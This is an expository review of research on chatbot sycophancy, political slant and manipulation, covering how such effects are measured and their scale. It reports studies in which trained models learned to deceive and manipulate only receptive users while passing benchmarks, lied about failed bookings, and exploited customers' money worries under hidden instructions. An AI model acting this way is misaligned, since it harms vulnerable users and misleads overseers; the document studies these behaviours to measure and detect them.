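The models may have already guessed who was asking. When asked to describe who was probably asking an ordinary test question, they named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time, often because of the multiple-choice format. In 75% of cases, they also predicted that this person wanted the Democratic answer. Some of what testers recorded as political slant may therefore be sycophancy towards them.

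A model could read the sentence about being a Republican as a request to answer like one, which would inflate the effect. But the results moved in the same direction, though less far, when the person claimed to work for a left-wing or right-wing think tank. The models' guesses about the asker may also not be what determined their answers. The finding still matters for whether models push all users the same way or push each user towards their own view. A model that leans left with strangers and right with known conservatives would move a country's average opinion less than its test score suggests, and might instead widen the gap between left and right. Most users don't state their party, so the outcome depends on how much a model infers about them from what else they write.

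### Manipulation aimed at a few users

A quirk that appears only with certain people is harder to find. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how one could arise by accident. They studied what would happen if a developer trained a chatbot on its users' ratings, such as a thumbs up, instead of the judgments of paid annotators. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users. Some users discussed a bad habit with a chatbot therapist, while others tried to book a ticket, wondered whether to try something risky, or brought up politics.

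In each round of training, the chatbot held many conversations with simulated users, who rated them. The researchers adjusted the model to produce more replies like those in the best-rated conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated ones, then used the adjusted model in the next round. At first, every simulated user rated bad behaviour highly. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and telling customers that failed bookings had succeeded.

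Not all real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, so Williams and colleagues made only some users in the therapy conversations receptive to such encouragement. The others preferred good advice. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user, and the receptive users' profiles described traits such as being gullible or depending too much on the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were receptive, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The result also held when the profiles did not mention gullibility. The training rewarded this split because the chatbot would have lost the majority's approval by encouraging everyone's harmful habits, and the receptive users' approval by giving everyone good advice.

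Average scores hide this pattern. If 2% of users were receptive, and the chatbot misbehaved in 80% of conversations with them and in none of the others, its overall rate would be 1.6%. Public benchmarks were even less useful for detecting the problem, because nothing in their questions suggested that a user was receptive. The model trained with 2% receptive users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

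Attempts to repair the model could make the problem harder to see. When the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, benchmark scores improved but the harm barely fell, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking customers out of travelling.

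The experiment shows that a common kind of training can produce targeted manipulation without anyone intending it, but not that any commercial chatbot has learned to do this. The researchers chose the weaknesses of their simulated users, and the largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Real people's susceptibility may also be less fixed than a trait written into a simulated user's profile. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's compliance depended on whether a message appealed to authority or urgency, even when the task was similar. The vulnerable 2% could therefore include different people from week to week, which would make them harder to identify in advance.

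Later work has tested far more models for a related behaviour. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied assistants that a business has secretly told to promote something. They first asked each model to choose between two options, such as a refund and a travel voucher, and kept the cases where it had a clear preference. They then gave it hidden instructions to steer the customer to the other option. One customer wrote "Money is extremely tight for me right now", and a matched customer wrote that money was not an issue. Two judge models marked each reply that used the customer's situation as a reason to accept the promoted option. The researchers calculated

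targeting = (rate for vulnerable customers with the goal − without it) − (rate for matched customers with the goal − without it)

If the hidden goal raised the rate from 2% to 20% for customers short of money, and from 2% to 10% for comfortable ones, targeting would be 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points. Actual targeting across nine openly available models was 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 for emotional distress. Twelve of all 15 models targeted at least one of these weaknesses. But GPT-5.4-mini exploited money worries less than it exploited the matched statement, and GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever promoted the hidden goal. This suggests that developers can prevent the behaviour.

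This is not quite a quirk, because a business asked for the sales pitch. But the models used the customers' troubles even though the basic instruction did not mention them. The study covered single replies to invented customers and did not test whether anyone would have followed the advice. Such tests count attempts, which may be a poor guide to effects. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found in experiments with 10,101 people that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it changed minds.

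Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could spot the exploitation from the conversation alone. Language models with no special training were right at most 62% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Detectors they trained for the task reached 83% when they could read both the customer's message and the reply. Performance dropped when the customer had a kind of weakness missing from the detector's training, so a trained detector might well overlook a quirk nobody had anticipated.

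### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose that a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no case of a quirk. The true rate could be zero, or the developer could have been lucky. If a quirk occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* randomly chosen conversations all turn out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual approach is to find the rate at which such luck would happen only 5% of the time:

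(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 clean conversations, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of tests of that size would have found at least one case. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.03% means 30,000 affected conversations. To lower the bound to 100 a day, the developer would need three million clean conversations.

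This calculation assumes that the developer recognises every case. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the trained detector missed up to 28.6% of the exploitative replies that openly available models gave to vulnerable customers. At that miss rate, the bound rises to about 4.2 in 10,000, or 42,000 conversations a day. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are independent. Running 500 questions 20 times each produces 10,000 answers but covers only 500 situations, and the quirk may occur only in situations that were not tested.

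The bound fails if the tests do not resemble real use. If a model misbehaves in half of its conversations with 2% of users, and never with anyone else, it misbehaves in 1% of all conversations, or a million a day. A random sample of 10,000 real conversations would contain about 100 cases. But if the developer's test messages never resemble those of the 2%, all 10,000 tests will be clean, and the formula will give a maximum of 30,000 a day, when the true number is about 33 times that. Running more of the same tests would lower the bound and so increase the error. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment usually guessed that a researcher was asking, so a model might respond differently even to a realistic question because of its format.

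Sampling real traffic, as OpenAI did for political bias and Anthropic has done for severe cases, removes much of this problem. Usually only the company can do this, and outsiders need to know the sample size. A random sample in which the quirk never appeared would need about 30,000 responses to support a figure below 0.01%, and OpenAI's post does not give its sample size. Even a perfect random sample provides little information about small groups. Among 10,000 real conversations, only about 200 would come from a group that makes up 2% of users, and if the quirk appeared in none of them, it could still affect 1.5% of that group's conversations. A tester who suspects that lonely users are at risk would learn more from 10,000 conversations with lonely users than from another million with all users, but testers can only target groups they have thought to check.

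## Measuring what the behaviour does to the people exposed

A chatbot can flatter its users constantly without changing their beliefs or behaviour if they expect the praise and ignore it. Researchers therefore try to measure the effect per exposure, which is the average change in a belief or behaviour that one conversation causes compared with a stated alternative, such as a more critical chatbot, a talk with a friend or no advice at all. Several experiments on flattery appear to contradict each other partly because they used different alternatives.

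These experiments measure how chatbots affect people when nobody has set out to persuade them. Chatbots that campaigners build to win votes raise separate questions.

### Chatbots as judges of a quarrel

The best-known evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Science* in March 2026. They first compared 11 models with people. Their material was 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements that mentioned a questionable action, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. For the advice requests, the human answers came from professional columnists and from the replies that Reddit users had voted highest. A language model then judged whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, and the researchers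 calculated

endorsement rate = endorsed / (endorsed + disapproved)

The study's headline result, that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", understates the difference if taken literally. People endorsed the user 39% of the time, while the models did so about 87% of the time on average, with rates from 77% to 94%, according to a table in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues. The models were therefore more than twice as likely as people to endorse the user, a gap of about 48 percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a model was 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view, which would put the models' rate at only about 58%.

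These rates leave out answers that took no explicit side, which were the majority (57% to 86% of answers, depending on the model, and 68% of human answers). When all answers are counted, the models explicitly endorsed the user about 25% of the time and people about 12%, a gap of only 13 points. But people openly disapproved in 19% of their answers, and the models in about 3%, so much of what the study calls sycophancy is a failure to object. The models were still more approving than people under nearly every counting method the researchers tried.

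On the Reddit disputes, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for people. The human figure is zero because the researchers picked only posts where the forum had found the poster at fault. Any mistake a model made on these posts counted as flattery, and researchers would need posts with the opposite verdict to distinguish flattery from other mistakes. On the questionable actions, the models' endorsement rates averaged 47% and ranged from 22% to 71%. The tests ran between March and August 2025, on models that companies have since replaced.

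The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from the forum. In one dispute, a man had told his family about his wife's pregnancy three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum that the poster was in the wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with GPT-4o. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour.

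People who discussed their own quarrel with the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points (25%) more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and their willingness to repair the relationship was 0.49 points (10%) lower. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2.0 points for being in the right and 1.0 to 1.5 for repair, perhaps because people are easier to sway about a quarrel they have never had. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

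The effects did not depend much on age, personality or experience with AI. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had written it, but flattery changed both groups' judgment by a similar amount. A friendlier tone made no significant difference either. In the live chats, the flattering version raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, which may be how it reduced people's willingness to apologise.

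The flattering chatbot was realistic, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users at similar rates when the researchers gave them the same conversations without special instructions. But few people would choose to consult the critical version, which was instructed to condemn users whatever they had done. The experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from flattery. The published percentages imply that people rated themselves at about 5.2 after flattery and 4.2 after criticism. Criticism accounts for most of that gap if they would have rated themselves 5.0 without any advice, but flattery accounts for most of it if they would have chosen 4.3.

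The live experiment also can't show who was right. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous, low-stakes quarrels, so the critical version may have persuaded some people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. The imagined disputes are better evidence of error, since outsiders had already judged the poster to be at fault.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little reason to reduce flattery. The result shows that people prefer a supportive chatbot to one that tells them they behaved immorally, but an honest and tactful chatbot might have scored just as well.

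### What the person would have done instead

Tappin's main objection in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* is to the comparison made in the *Science* study. He accepts that the study measured the effect of more sycophantic AI against less sycophantic AI. But he argues that whether chatbots harm people depends on what those people would otherwise have done, and few would have asked an AI instructed to condemn them. They might have complained to a spouse or a colleague, who could easily be more flattering than any chatbot. The human answers in the first part of the study came from strangers and columnists, who have less reason than a friend to be kind.

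Tappin also gives examples in which the conclusion depends on what the chatbot is compared with. In one experiment, people who spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3 felt less lonely afterwards, by about as much as people who talked to an anonymous stranger online. Watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts had no such effect. The chatbot therefore looks helpful compared with YouTube but no better than a stranger. It might look harmful compared with time spent with friends, which the experiment did not test.

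His objection applies fully to the claim that chatbots make society worse. It is weaker against the narrower claim that flattery is harmful, because a developer can often change how much a model flatters without withdrawing the model. The developer therefore needs to compare the model with a more candid version of itself. If the candid version would leave users better off, flattery harms them, even when the flattering version helps them more than a friend would. The *Science* study attempted this comparison, but used a condemning chatbot instead of a candid one.

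One experiment could address both claims. Researchers would recruit people who were in the middle of a quarrel and had not yet asked for advice, then randomly assign them to an ordinary chatbot, a candid version of it, a friend of their choice, a web search or nothing. A month later, they would ask both sides of the quarrel whether they had made up. A survey would also have to establish what people do when they have no chatbot. With only two alternatives, the effect of having the chatbot would be

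effect = chatbot − (share who would ask a friend × result with a friend + share who would ask nobody × result alone)

Suppose that 50% of people make up after using the chatbot, 48% after asking a friend and 60% after thinking it over alone. If half of the users would otherwise have asked a friend and half would have thought it over alone, 54% would have made up without the chatbot, so it lowers the rate by 4 percentage points. If nine in ten would have asked a friend, the rate without the chatbot is 49.2%, so the chatbot raises it by 0.8 points, even though it behaves identically in both cases. This calculation assumes that friends would do equally well for people who don't normally ask them, which may not be true. Tappin adds that the alternatives could change as chatbots spread, because the friend somebody would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot too.

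### An experiment with a no-chatbot group

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* provides one of the missing comparisons. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists and psychologists often study, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest or how much tax somebody owes. Most of the decisions had real money at stake. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without advice, while others first chatted for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

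The researchers wanted to know whether the chatbot drove people with opposite leanings further apart. They called one direction of each decision "up" and calculated

change in gap = shift among people leaning up − shift among people leaning down

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people leaning up and people leaning down by 0.216 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely choices varied without a chatbot. People leaning up came down by 0.113, and people leaning down went up by 0.103. The two groups were about 1.03 apart without a chatbot, so the conversation closed roughly a fifth of the distance. If flattery had hardened people's views, the gap would have widened and the result would have been positive instead of negative. By the study's fairly lenient standard for significance, the chatbot brought people closer together on ten of the 30 decisions and pushed them apart on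 one.

This happened even though the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The researchers suggest that the other 38% mattered more, because people have probably already thought of the arguments for their leaning but not the arguments against it. In support of this, people who had used the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors on decisions with a correct answer. Of 249 specialists who predicted the outcome, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people apart instead.

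Extra flattery still appears to have cancelled most of the benefit of the advice. The more sycophantic version, which gave 77% of its considerations to the user's side, changed the gap by only −0.033, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the no-chatbot group, the experiment would have found only that extra flattery left people about 0.18 standard deviations further apart, which would have seemed to support the worry about polarisation. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no such group, so a similar benefit could have gone undetected.

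Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to contradict the preference for flattery in the *Science* study. Both results can be true if people like some approval, dislike condemnation and find constant praise unhelpful. Commercial pressure would then keep chatbots moderately flattering but wouldn't make them increasingly so.

The experiment had a large sample and real stakes, but sharing a few dollars with a stranger is very different from fighting with a husband. Participants had formed their leanings only moments earlier and had little pride invested in them. Three of the decisions were also yes-or-no choices, so somebody already leaning towards yes couldn't move further. When the researchers used people's certainty for those three instead, the gap still shrank, but by less (0.134). The result is good evidence against the claim that sycophantic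 chatbots generally entrench whatever people think, but it provides little evidence about people who are hurt or angry and want somebody to take their side.

### Growing surer without learning more

Flattery does more damage when the chatbot also controls what evidence the user sees. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how this could mislead even a perfectly logical person. Suppose a woman is trying to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. She suspects the rule is "even numbers that go up by two", but it is just "even numbers". For simplicity, say 10 possible sets fit her rule and 100 fit the real one, and she initially thinks the two rules are equally likely. She asks the chatbot for examples, and it chooses ones that fit her rule.

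She assumes that the chatbot is drawing examples at random from everything the real rule allows. If her rule were correct, each set she sees would have had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing. If the broader rule were correct, it would have had a 1 in 100 chance. Each example therefore makes her rule look ten times more likely relative to the other:

odds on her rule after n examples = (1/10 ÷ 1/100)ⁿ = 10ⁿ

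After two examples, she is 99% sure of a rule that is wrong. If the chatbot had really picked at random, the first example would have contradicted her rule 90% of the time. The chatbot never told her anything false, since every set it gave her obeyed the real rule. Her mistake was to treat examples chosen to suit her as independent evidence, and she would have avoided it if she had known how the chatbot chose them.

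Batista and Griffiths tested this by having 557 people play such a game with GPT-5.1. Over three rounds, participants saw a set of even numbers, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. With the ordinary model, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points. When the chatbot presented random sets of even numbers instead, 29.5% found the rule, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. When it was instructed to pick sets that fitted the participant's guess, the results were close to the ordinary model's, as 8.4% found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points.

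The results on confidence fit the theory well, but the results on discovery are less clear. The researchers had planned to compare the version that picked sets to confirm the participant's guess with one that picked sets to contradict it. With the contradicting version, 14.1% of participants found the rule, which was not significantly better than the 8.4% with the confirming version. The fivefold difference between random sets and the ordinary model came from an exploratory comparison. The exact size of the fall in confidence is also uncertain, because 16% of the random group left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group.

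Another version, told to praise participants enthusiastically, did no worse than the ordinary model, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. This difference could be chance, but it suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the compliments. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the share of supporting arguments also predicted people's choices better than flattering language did. A developer who removes the flattery but leaves the one-sided selection of evidence may therefore fix very little.

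The ordinary chatbot made people more confident in both experiments. It also made their economic decisions more accurate, presumably because it pointed out things they had overlooked. In the number game, it kept the useful evidence from them. Whether a conversation helps or harms may depend mostly on whether the user hears the facts that count against their idea.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, looked for a similar effect in practical work. They asked 24 students with little experience of machine learning to fix two prediction programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a corrective one for the other. A hidden model with access to the solutions identified the student's misconceptions, which the agreeable chatbot endorsed and the other corrected. When students had no misconception, the two chatbots were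 meant to behave alike.

With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their mistaken beliefs, spent more time following unhelpful advice and produced significantly worse programs. They relied on the two chatbots to about the same degree, and most did not notice the difference. This is striking because the students could check how well their programs performed at any time, while someone asking for advice about a marriage has no such check. But the sample of 24 is very small, and the corrective chatbot had help from a model that knew the answers, so the experiment compares flattery with something close to an ideal tutor. It also had no group of students working alone, and they might have done worse than students with either chatbot.

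### Political views and ordinary use

Experiments on political opinions bear more directly on the worry about society than experiments with number games. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. According to Batista and Griffiths, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots left participants with more extreme attitudes and greater certainty. Participants also came to see themselves as more intelligent and empathetic, and rated the sycophantic answers more highly. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* noted at the time that the study had not yet been peer reviewed.

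*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* describes the political results more cautiously, reporting that standard models had no effect on attitudes, while versions that explicitly flattered or challenged people sometimes did. The null result is more relevant to ordinary chatbots. The other results show what might happen if a company made its model much more flattering, as OpenAI did by accident in April 2025. The results also suggest that the sycophancy testers find in nearly every model doesn't necessarily lead to political effects, perhaps because people discount a moderate amount of it.

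The change-in-gap measure can't detect a political slant, because a slant moves both groups the same way and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Averaging the two groups' shifts across the 30 economic decisions would not help either, because an upward shift means giving more money in one decision and naming a higher price for two bags of coffee in another. A test of slant has to compare average opinion after people read a model's usual answers on a political topic with average opinion after people read a balanced text containing the same amount of information.

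Studies of factual knowledge partly measure how chatbots affect the people who use them. Tappin describes two experiments in which people used ChatGPT, searched the internet or did neither before answering questions about American crime rates and vaccine safety. Chatbot users and searchers both ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who did neither, with no detectable difference between the two groups. A British study later found the same pattern with newer chatbots and more topics, including immigration and climate change. Compared with material by scientific organisations, chatbots had mixed results and sometimes left people with less accurate beliefs.

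These findings make it less plausible that everyday use leaves people much worse informed than a search engine would, but they do not rule out a slant. A model could correct a user's large error about the crime rate while describing the possible remedies in a way that favours one party, and a test of accuracy would detect only the correction.

### What one sitting leaves out

Cheng and colleagues, Batista and Griffiths, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* all measured their effects in the same session as the conversation. The effect on a society also depends on how much of the change remains a week later. A single-session study can measure the amount *e* that one conversation adds to a mistaken belief, but not how much of it fades before the next one. The same result is therefore compatible with a total that levels off near *e* over repeated conversations and with one that grows to many times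 *e*.

Repetition could also change the size of each dose. People may get used to flattery and stop noticing it. If each conversation has 20% less effect than the one before and nothing fades, the total stops growing at

e + 0.8e + 0.64e + … = 5e

Growing trust could have the opposite effect, if users who come to rely on a chatbot question it less. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* provides a little evidence on repetition. The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.18 standard deviations over the first five decisions and by 0.24 over the last five, a difference that could easily be chance. People who used AI at least weekly outside the experiment also moved more towards the middle than others did. This doesn't suggest that regular use makes people easier to entrench, although regular users may differ from other people in many ways. The experiment also covered only ten unrelated decisions in about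 an hour, which is very different from returning to the same grievance every night for a month.

There is also a gap in the evidence on behaviour. In the economic experiment, people made choices with real money, which is stronger evidence than an opinion on a scale. But Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they were willing to do, and the letters in the imagined disputes were never sent. Someone who feels less like apologising straight after a chat may still apologise the next morning, or when the other person gets in touch first. But even a small delay in apologising could let a quarrel grow.

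Researchers' ethical duty to debrief participants makes follow-up harder. At the end of the live experiment, participants learned that the researchers had assigned the chatbot's stance and that it was not a real judgment of their behaviour. This probably weakened any remaining effect. A later survey of the same people would have measured the effect of flattery followed by a correction, which ordinary users don't get.

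Longer experiments are feasible. In one that Tappin describes, people reported their loneliness every day for a week, and those who talked to GPT-4 were less lonely on most days. In a four-week trial, a specially trained therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. Tappin points out that being on a waiting list may itself make people feel worse, so the chatbot's benefit could look larger than it was. Both experiments tested whether talking to a chatbot helps, without isolating the effect of flattery or slant.

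Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with an AI that was deliberately trying to persuade people durably reduced their belief in conspiracy theories. But a conversation full of evidence against a belief may have a more lasting effect than a few agreeable remarks, so that result is a poor guide to how quickly the effects of flattery fade. Researchers could learn more by giving regular users either the normal version of a chatbot or a more candid one for several months, and checking their beliefs and relationships during the trial and again some time after it ended.

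| Study | Comparison | Effect | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined disputes (1,605 people) | Flattering reply or critical reply | Feeling in the right 1.5 to 2.0 points higher out of 7; willingness to repair 1.0 to 1.5 points lower | Same session |
| Cheng and colleagues, real quarrels (800) | Flattering chatbot or condemning chatbot | Feeling in the right 1.04 points higher; willingness to repair 0.49 points lower | Same session |
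| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (1,510) | Ordinary chatbot or no chatbot | Opposite leanings 0.216 standard deviations closer together | Same session |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (same people) | More sycophantic chatbot or no chatbot | No significant change in the gap | Same session |
| Batista and Griffiths (557 across five groups) | Ordinary chatbot or random examples | 5.9% found the rule, against 29.5%; confidence up 5.4 points, against down 56.8 | Same session |
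| Rathje and colleagues (3,285 across three experiments) | Chatbots with different levels of sycophancy | More extreme and certain attitudes with sycophantic versions; no effect of standard models on political attitudes | After brief conversations |
| Bo and colleagues (24) | Agreeable chatbot or corrective chatbot | Fewer misconceptions corrected; worse programs | During and after the task |
| Loneliness experiment described by Tappin | Daily talks with GPT-4 or no assigned talks | Less loneliness on most days | Daily for a week |

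## Counting rare but severe cases

The experiments in the last section measured average effects, and an average can hide a harm that is severe but rare. If a chatbot badly harmed one user in 10,000, an experiment with 1,510 people would have a 14% chance of including at least one such user. Among a popular chatbot's users, the same rate would produce a great many cases.

The simplest way scale matters is that rare but severe harms add up across many users, even if they don't push people in the same direction or reinforce one another. But very low rates are hard to measure, and when someone in a conversation is in trouble, the conversation may not have caused it.

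### A million and a half conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure such a rate. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The four researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Anthropic's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025, and looked for three ways a chatbot might disempower someone. It could distort the person's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgments with its own, or lead them to act against their own values.

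A transcript seldom shows what a user truly values or what they did next. The researchers therefore mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could have one of these effects, whether or not it did.

A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation's potential for all three kinds of distortion, from "none" to "severe". Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild reality distortion potential, while confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information counted as severe. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written.

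Opus found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of the whole sample, or about 1,140 conversations. It found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048%, or about 720, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%, or about 270. It found no actual distortion of value judgments.

The 720 conversations with signs of actual reality distortion may include some with only moderate potential for it, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not show that 63% of the severe cases did real damage. A closer analysis in the same study drew on 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential. If those were all the conversations at these two levels, about one in ten showed signs of actual distortion.

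In the actual cases, users had come to believe in things like coordinated surveillance or vast financial frauds. Some had sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Most users still held the belief when the conversation ended. People who had acted against their own values had typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and felt that the words weren't theirs.

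Flattery was the most common mechanism of reality distortion, and outright invention was rare. Typically, a user asked whether a suspicion was crazy, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user built a larger theory on that reply. In most of these conversations, the distortion grew over time.

The risk also depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of Claude's traffic. A chatbot that people use mainly for personal advice could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if it behaved the same way.

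### What 76,000 conversations a day would mean

Sharma and colleagues project their result onto a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

About 76,000 conversations a day would have severe potential for reality distortion, and about 48,000 would show signs of actual distortion. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, which would mean more than 300,000 such conversations a day.

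These are counts of conversations, not people. Over a year, 76,000 a day adds up to 27.7 million conversations. They could come from 76,000 people who each have one every day, or from many millions who each have only one. The first group would probably be in much more danger, but the study could not tell these two cases apart because it looked at each conversation in isolation.

The rate is also uncertain. To check Opus, the researchers compared its ratings with a person's on 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly in 74% of them and were within one step of each other in 96%, which is good agreement for such a subjective task. But small errors can greatly distort the count of a rare category. If Opus wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as the 1,140 it reported. Fifty conversations are too few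 to rule this out, since even perfect agreement on all 50 would leave error rates of up to about 6% possible.

Other errors make the count too low. In a separate check, the screening model threw out about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Users who later regret acting on Claude's advice may never return to say so, and people who have adopted a false belief don't usually say that it is false. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably lower bounds, and warn against treating any of their rates as precise. The 76,000 is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate of conversations that could do harm.

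To see whether the problem was growing, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal conversations cannot fully explain the change. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, whereas a new model would be expected to cause a sudden jump.

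The people leaving ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer plain mistakes, users complain about them less, and emotional conversations make up a larger share of the remaining complaints. The trend is a reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that ordinary use of Claude became more harmful.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with disempowerment potential, which fits earlier experiments in which people preferred flattery. They also favoured conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not those in which they had sent a message they regretted. This makes sense, because people notice when they regret something but can't easily tell when they are deluded. A company that relied on ratings to find its worst conversations would therefore miss many of them, and might count them as successes.

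Training on such ratings could make matters worse, so the researchers also tested a standard preference model on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. When they selected the answers the model scored highest from up to 32 candidates, the share of disempowering answers changed little. The model's scores did not simply reproduce users' preferences, but selecting by them did little to prevent disempowering answers.

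### Users in crisis and the missing background rate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for people instead of conversations. It reports that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and a partly overlapping 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

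ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was 560,000 people and 0.15% was 1.2 million. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* puts its audience at more than 900 million a year later. If the shares had stayed the same, they would amount to about 630,000 and 1.35 million people. The shares may well have changed, though, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could shift materially as its methods and users changed.

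OpenAI counted people who showed signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT had caused the crisis or given a bad answer. Somebody who had been ill for years and received careful advice to see a doctor would be among the 560,000. Landymore, in *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering*, nevertheless presented the figures as perhaps the clearest insight yet into psychosis that ChatGPT causes. The article also says 2.4 million users confided suicidal thoughts, which is double the 1.2 million that 0.15% of 800 million comes to.

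*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes how the cost, delay and stigma of professional care can drive people in distress to chatbots. In a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, 13.1% had consulted generative AI about their mental health. A chatbot could therefore have an unusually large number of troubled users without making anyone ill. But Mills Rodrigo also cites anecdotal reports of delusions in people with no earlier mental illness, so pre-existing illness may not account for every case.

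To estimate how many cases a chatbot causes, researchers would need to know how often the same people would have shown these signs without it:

extra cases = users × (rate with the chatbot − rate without it)

Suppose that the true rate among ChatGPT's 800 million users is 0.07%. If the background rate, meaning the rate without ChatGPT, would have been 0.06%, ChatGPT causes 80,000 extra cases. If it would have been 0.07%, there are no extra cases, and if it would have been 0.08%, ChatGPT prevents 80,000 cases. Researchers would need to know the background rate to within about a hundredth of a percentage point to distinguish a serious public-health problem from a benefit.

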